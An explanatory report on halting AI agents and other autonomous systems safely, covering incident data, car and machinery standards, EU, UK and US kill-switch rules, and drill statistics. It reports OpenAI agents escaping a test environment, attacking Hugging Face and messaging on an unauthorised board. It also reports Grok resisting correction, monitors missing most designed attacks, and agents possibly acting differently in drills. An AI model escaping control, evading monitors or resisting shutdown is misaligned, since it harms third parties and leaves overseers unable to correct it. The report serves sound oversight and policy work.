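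OpenAI's staff already knew about the escapes in late May, and the June alert came two weeks before the attack. A third warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI later introduced a rule that pauses work automatically if staff leave an alert unresolved, which at least addresses that weakness.

Outside investigators have checked only part of what happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings in May and June fall outside that period, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of them.

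### Perez's analysis of 1,400 incidents

Six cases can't show how often stops fail. Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, looked for a broader pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms from AI systems. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents from 2003 onwards. Perez used 80 to develop his questions and coded the other 1,400.

Two language models from different companies, Claude and Codex, answered the same questions about every incident without access to each other's answers. They first decided whether the AI system was central to the harm, which excluded 187 incidents and left 1,213. They then recorded what stopped the system, if anything did. Finally, they judged whether a stop had been available and, if not, whether the technology was missing or the legal authority to use it. Perez resolved disagreements by rules he had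 registered beforehand and decided the difficult cases himself.

No stop occurred in 972 of the 1,213 retained incidents, or about 80 per cent. In 340 of those 972, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. The other 632, about half of all retained incidents, had no stop available, although Perez judged that one was possible in every case.

Perez concludes that the missing element was mostly legal, as it was in 506 of those 632 incidents. For example, American courts continued to use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, after researchers had documented its inaccuracy and racial bias. Such a program is technically easy to switch off, but nobody with the authority to do so did.

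For autonomous agents, the picture is quite different. Perez's counts and percentages imply the following breakdown.

| Type of system | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Technology missing | Legal authority missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 155 | 190 | 71 | 467 | 883 |
| Assists a human decision | 48 | 103 | 25 | 34 | 210 |
| Agentic | 38 | 47 | 30 | 5 | 120 |
| All | 241 | 340 | 126 | 506 | 1,213 |

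The missing element was legal authority in only 5 of the 120 incidents with agentic systems, which here include self-driving cars and robots, and technology in 30. Most often, somebody had a way to stop the system and didn't use it, as with the warnings at OpenAI. An organisation that runs agents therefore has good reason to decide in advance who must act on an alert.

These numbers warrant caution. Only 6 of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, compared with 15 for vehicles and 8 for robots. Perez also reports that the two models' answers matched less often on a system's autonomy than on what had stopped it. None of his registered hypotheses covered the breakdown by autonomy.

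The finding about legal authority also depends on how Perez classified certain harms. He counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps because victims mainly lacked a legal remedy. He acknowledges that no technology can reliably screen out such content beforehand, so another researcher might call many of these gaps technical. The two models agreed in only 60 per cent of incidents on whether a stop was available. When Perez re-examined 24 difficult cases on which both had agreed, he changed five.

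Perez also counts an incident as not stopped if the company withdraws the product only after the harm is complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop. Under this definition, an accident that is over in a second can almost never count as stopped.

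Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew products in 76 cases, government agencies intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or other providers in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system accounted for only 32.

Resistance to being stopped was very rare. Perez found two examples. In 2022 a Cruise car pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. An ordinary fault could produce the same behaviour, so neither example shows that a system tried to avoid shutdown for the reasons in the off-switch game.

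### Missing successes and missing denominators

An incident database collects things that went wrong. If a car brakes for a pedestrian and nobody is hurt, usually nobody reports it. Perez points out that the database accepts near harms, so it can include some successful stops, but a stop that prevents harm without anyone noticing is much less likely to appear.

This bias can be large. Suppose stops work in a proportion $p$ of dangerous situations, and that people report a proportion $r_s$ of the successes and $r_f$ of the failures. The proportion of reported incidents that include a successful stop is then

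$$\frac{p\,r_s}{p\,r_s+(1-p)\,r_f}.$$

If stops work 95 per cent of the time, and people report 1 per cent of the successes and 80 per cent of the failures, successes will make up about 19 per cent of the reports. A database could therefore look much like Perez's even if almost every stop worked, or if most stops failed and people reported successes and failures equally often. Nobody knows the reporting rates, so the 80 per cent share of failures in Perez's database can't be used to estimate how likely a stop is to fail.

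The total number of opportunities is also usually unknown. The Waymo blackout is a partial exception, with 1,593 long stoppages and over 7,000 dark signals crossed, or about one stoppage for every four or five crossings. This isn't a true failure rate, because some cars may have stopped more than once at the same signal and others may have stopped somewhere else. For Auto GCAS, the Air Force publicises the saves, but the public figures don't include every activation.

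Reports can also omit the stop itself. Cruise's first two written reports to the federal road safety regulator did not mention that the car had moved again and dragged the pedestrian. Anyone classifying the crash from those reports would have recorded an ordinary emergency stop after a collision.

For software agents, the missing information is often technical. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviewed published incidents and found nine in which the reports don't establish whether the agent could have completed its task within its permitted limits. It also points out that if an agent tries to stop but the program that runs its tool calls doesn't carry out the request, the record shows only the harmful outcome. Telling this apart from a case where the agent never tried to stop would require a log of every attempted stop, including those that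 worked, with the times of the order and the last effect.

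## Stop requirements in standards and law, and how they are tested

In many countries, a manufacturer may not sell a car that drives itself on the motorway until an approval authority has seen it stop in a test. Most software agents face no comparable test. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to write stop requirements for AI, but they disagree about who may order a stop, and they rarely say how fast the system must stop or what condition it must be in afterwards.

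### Minimum risk manoeuvres in cars

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes on a motorway while the driver is ready to take over. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the version that took effect on 4 January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to the regulation.

When the system can no longer drive, it demands that the driver take over. If nobody responds, the car carries out a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which is the regulation's term for the fallback:

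1. A light, together with a sound or vibration, warns the driver. The warning becomes more insistent after four seconds at the latest.
2. The car starts the manoeuvre and its hazard lights no earlier than ten seconds after the warning began. After a severe failure, it may start at once.
3. It slows down, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder very briefly to rouse the driver, or after a severe failure.
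4. It comes to a standstill and doesn't move off again without manual input. The driver can switch the system back on only after restarting the engine.

The warning must give the driver at least ten seconds to react. For events the system knows about in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, it must also come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. At a steady 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking, so the warning must begin at least 524 metres before the exit. This requirement applies the safe-stop invariant, which lets the car continue only while it still has room to complete its fallback.

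The car must stop where it achieves the "greatest minimisation of risk achievable under the given circumstances", which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. This wording is open to the objection about minimal risk conditions, that a car with few abilities can meet the requirement by doing very little. But the regulation also sets a minimum ability for higher speeds, since a system can be approved to exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre.

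If the car's rear sensors detect nothing in a regular lane before such a lane change, the car must assume that a vehicle is approaching at the edge of their range, travelling 30 km/h above the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. This is more cautious than the Munich proofs, which assume that other drivers obey the law.

The rule against moving off again applies after a minimum risk manoeuvre, but a car that has braked to a standstill in an emergency may drive off automatically. This rule alone would therefore not have kept the Cruise car still after it hit the pedestrian.

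#### What the authority tests

On a closed track, testers can induce faults and push the car to the limits of its operating conditions. They check that the minimum risk manoeuvre ends only when the car has stopped or the driver takes over, that the hazard lights come on, and that the driver can't immediately reactivate the system. If the car can change lanes, they also watch it do so during the manoeuvre.

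Other track tests cover ordinary driving. The test car has to stop for a stationary car, a motorcycle, a pedestrian and a blocked lane, and must not hit a vehicle ahead that brakes at 6 m/s² or more. The authority chooses the speeds and positions, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune its car to a known test. Simulations can add to these tests but can't replace them.

The authority must also simulate a fault in at least one of the system's units and check the response. It is not allowed to test several simultaneous faults. If a system had 50 units, the minimum test would cover one of the 50 possible single faults and none of the 1,225 possible pairs. For the rest, the authority relies on the manufacturer's own hazard analysis, which it spot-checks. A successful test shows that the fallback works in the conditions tested, but a safety claim for the whole system still needs the analysis.

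### Emergency stops on machines

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency-stop functions, has applied the same principles to factory machinery for decades. One human action, such as pressing a red button, must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop function must always be available and must override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not disable protective measures such as those that free a trapped person.

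The machine must then stop without creating new hazards and without further help from anyone. Start commands have no effect until somebody resets the button by hand. The standard sets no general time limit for stopping. The stop category and how hard the machine should brake both depend on the risk assessment.

ISO 13850 also requires the parts that carry out the stop to meet at least performance level c, which means fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours of operation. None of the AI rules and proposals below includes a comparable number.

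Under the standard, an emergency stop can supplement guards and other safeguards but can't replace them. Likewise, a software agent with a stop button still needs the gate.

### The "safe state" in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a safe stop by name. The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

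Some high-risk systems serve sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and the operation of critical infrastructure. The others are AI in products that already need a safety assessment under EU law, such as lifts. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products.

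The Act doesn't define "safe state", sets no time limit for reaching one, and requires the ability to interrupt only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". Suppose a company stops an agent after a fault has caused it to wrongly reject 300 of 1,000 job applicants. Without a definition, it is unclear whether the system is in a safe state once the agent stops, or only once the company has found and corrected the rejections.

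Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed purposes, the provider makes this assessment without an outside body. The database migration would normally fall outside Article 14 because moving customer records isn't a listed purpose.

### The UK's advice on pulling the plug

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that ending an agent's process may not be enough to halt it. An organisation may also have to restrict network access and interrupt the connection between the agent and the computers that run its model.

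Each of these measures blocks something that the others may miss.

| Measure | What it prevents | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process | Further steps by that process | Sub-agents and scripts that the agent has started |
| Cut network access | New requests to outside services | Local work, and requests that outside services have accepted |
| Cut access to the model | New decisions by any agent that uses this connection | Scripts that need no further decisions |

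Together, these measures stop far more than a kill command, but they also obstruct recovery unless the recovery program keeps a separate, restricted network connection. The recovery program doesn't need a language model, so the operator can still cut off all access to the model.

Other parts of the NCSC's advice address problems that occurred in 2026. It warns that an agent can lose important constraints when the program compresses its context, as Summer Yue's agent did, and that organisations shouldn't rely on prompts alone. It also encourages them to make agents' traffic easy for outsiders to identify, for example by using internet addresses that anyone can look up. With such a label, Hugging Face's staff might have known whom to call several days sooner when the agents attacked.

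The NCSC recommends that named people be responsible for each agent's activity. It also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when someone is there to intervene. This is advice, so an organisation can deploy an agent without following it.

### Proposals in the United States

Members of Congress proposed several bills on stopping AI systems between July and September 2026, but none had become law by late September. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that there was no timetable for a vote on the AI bills then before Congress.

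| Proposal | Status in late September 2026 | Who could order a stop | What would have to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In the House since 23 July | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Anything from one account to the provider's whole system |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Senate fast track blocked on 16 September, House bill introduced on 24 September | The developer, under the Senate bill | An advanced model sold in the United States |
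| Stop Rogue AI Act | In the House since 15 September | Nobody, since it concerns technical standards | Nothing directly |
| California's executive order | Issued on 18 September | Nobody, since it requests recommendations | Nothing directly |

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed of these. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and earned their provider at least $500 million in the previous year. The provider would have to be able to stop running the model, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down.

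The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding actions from a monitor, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. This last category has no minimum level of harm, so on a broad reading it could include minor misbehaviour.

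In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Ted Lieu's office describes a power to slow or shut down systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is narrower in one respect, because it allows this only after an incident has occurred.

It must also have occurred outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the Secretary had no power to intervene, although the agents had by then left the controlled environment. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* notes that the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. But the sponsors' copy of the text is dated 13 July, eight days before that disclosure, so the drafters probably didn't have this attack in mind.

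The bill sets deadlines for reporting incidents and for reconsidering orders, but not for the stop itself. A company would have to report an incident within 15 days. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The request would fail if the Secretary didn't decide within five days. A company that violated an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. It would also have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where possible, and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable" after the order.

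The bill also does not require a safe end state. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and gradual measures, such as slowing a system down or moving the work that depends on it to a backup, but would not have to require those measures.

The bill would have the government verify compliance through an audit or inspection after a company reports that it has carried out an order. Unlike the procedure for cars, the bill doesn't explicitly require a test beforehand, so the first full trial of a shutdown could come during an emergency. The Secretary might be able to add tests when writing the rules, and would have to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns.

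#### The other proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers of advanced AI to install a kill switch but let them decide whether to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and that Senator Rand Paul objected and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. The objection blocked the unanimous consent request, but the Senate can still pass the bill through its regular process.

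ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a separate bill with the same name in the House. The article also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop standards and guidelines for controlling agents. Press accounts of these bills mention neither a time limit nor a safe end state, but the standards could include both.

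California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took a slower approach with an executive order that asked experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and on independent checks that the shutoffs work, according to Gulf News. The checks are the more promising part, because they would address the problem that the AI Kill Switch Act leaves until after an order.

The developer knows the system and can stop an agent sooner than a government official can, but it would lose revenue and be embarrassed by doing so. An official has less reason to hesitate but first has to find out what is happening. Perez's incident data suggest that people who can stop an agent often don't. If so, giving either of them the authority would not help much by itself. A duty to act on alerts would address that failure more directly.

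### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Under a rule OpenAI has set for itself, staff paged with one of its monitor's most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The rule makes stopping the default, as in the Munich cars, so the agents have to pause if the responders are unsure or still arguing when the time is up. Accounts differ on whether a person has to carry out OpenAI's pause. CyberScoop describes it as automatic, whereas Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the responders pause the activity and that OpenAI is still working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

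At 20 records a second, the migration agent would finish all 10,000 records in a little over eight minutes, well before the 30 minutes were up. If a gate held back irreversible actions as soon as the alert sounded, the 30 minutes would cause some delay while the responders investigated, but no permanent harm.

The rule also does nothing until the monitor raises an alert, so it is of little use if the monitor misses half of what it should catch. Anthropic, another AI developer, ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each against its own monitoring and reported the results in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Axios, the monitor caught 8 of the attacks every time and 20 of them never. The other 12 must have been caught between one and nine times each, so the monitor detected between 23 and 47 per cent of attempts. Anthropic designed these attacks specially, so the figures don't predict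 how often the monitor would miss real ones.

### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire proposes that organisations give agents access to their systems only after the agents pass a *stand-down drill*. The tester orders the agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and have ceased all activity. The drill must include teams of agents, because testing one agent can miss what several do together. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on an unauthorised board.

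The two checks show that the agents have stopped, but not that they have stopped safely. In a drill for the migration, the tester should also count the customer records. If any customer has no record, or two that conflict, the recovery program has failed, even if every agent is idle. The tester should repeat the count after the slowest outside service has had time to finish, because late effects are common.

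#### What 100 successes show

Suppose a stop fails with probability $p$ each time. The chance of 100 successes in a row is then

$$(1-p)^{100},$$

which falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about 3 per cent. A hundred clean drills therefore rule out failure rates above about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, but nothing lower.

| Drills without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
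|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of the 100 drills fails, the limit rises to about 4.7 per cent. An organisation that fixes the fault has to start counting again, because the earlier drills tested a different system.

Each agent must meet a much stricter requirement when it works in a team. If each agent independently ignores a stop order 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one agent in a team of 100 keeps going is 63 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping all of them, the failure rate per agent must be below about 0.05 per cent, and establishing that would take nearly 6,000 single-agent drills without a failure. If the agents share a faulty component, they may instead all fail at once, and single-agent drills would not show how bad that could be.

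The calculation assumes that drills resemble real emergencies. A drill on a quiet afternoon, with staff waiting at their desks, doesn't show how well a stop would work at 3 am on an overloaded network. Repeating one scenario 100 times shows little about other scenarios. An agent might also behave differently if it can tell it is in a drill.

Drills are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a stop fails one time in ten, 22 drills have a 90 per cent chance of exposing the problem. Kiteworks, a software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 per cent of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60 per cent it had forecast, according to ITPro.

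### Shutdowns that disrupt essential services

Opponents of mandatory kill switches worry about how they would affect whatever depends on the system. When Paul blocked the Senate bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that businesses could lose essential workflows overnight if a model became unavailable.

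Supporters reply that organisations can prepare by listing where they use AI and which provider each use depends on, arranging an alternative model, and keeping a manual procedure for the most important work. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says that whatever depends on the model has to keep working through a shutdown. Small companies will find this hardest, since they are more likely to rely on a single model.

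A stop can also be narrower than a complete shutdown. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account. A fault that affects only one customer's agents doesn't require interrupting a hospital that uses the same model.

The objection is strong against a switch that simply cuts everybody off, but weak against stop requirements in general, because it amounts to saying that a shutdown should leave dependent services in a safe state. A hospital needs enough notice to move its prescription checks to a backup or to pharmacists. The car regulation gives the driver at least ten seconds' notice in most cases. The AI Kill Switch Act does not guarantee a model's users any notice before the stop, so a hospital might learn of the order only when its software stopped responding.

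### Copies that run elsewhere

A developer can switch off only the computers it controls, so a downloaded or stolen copy of a model keeps running. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and data centres, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compared the task to shutting down the internet.

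Rebholz proposes defending locally, with each organisation controlling its own agents and keeping other people's out of its systems. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular suggests in the same IT Brew article that agents should have passwords and permissions that expire, so that even an agent nobody can find eventually loses access. Expiry protects the service that checks the permission, but it doesn't stop the agent from running or from attacking a service with weaker controls.

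The most far-reaching response is to control the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid *operating licence*. If the licensing authority refused to renew a chip's licence, the chip would stop working, regardless of who owned it or which copy of a model it was running. This would stop stolen copies that the developer can't shut down, if they ran on such chips.

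Versions of the technology already exist, but Axios reports that the institute considers them too easy for a determined attacker to bypass. Every country with access to the most advanced chips would also need to agree to build the mechanism into them. Chips already in use without it would keep working, and so would small models on ordinary computers.

It is also hard to choose how long each licence should last. If licences last 24 hours, a rogue agent could run for up to a day after the authority decides to stop it. If they last a minute, a brief failure at the authority could stop every licensed chip in the world, including those in hospitals and power stations. And if a harmful agent runs on the same chip as a recovery program that is repairing the harm, letting the licence expire would stop both.
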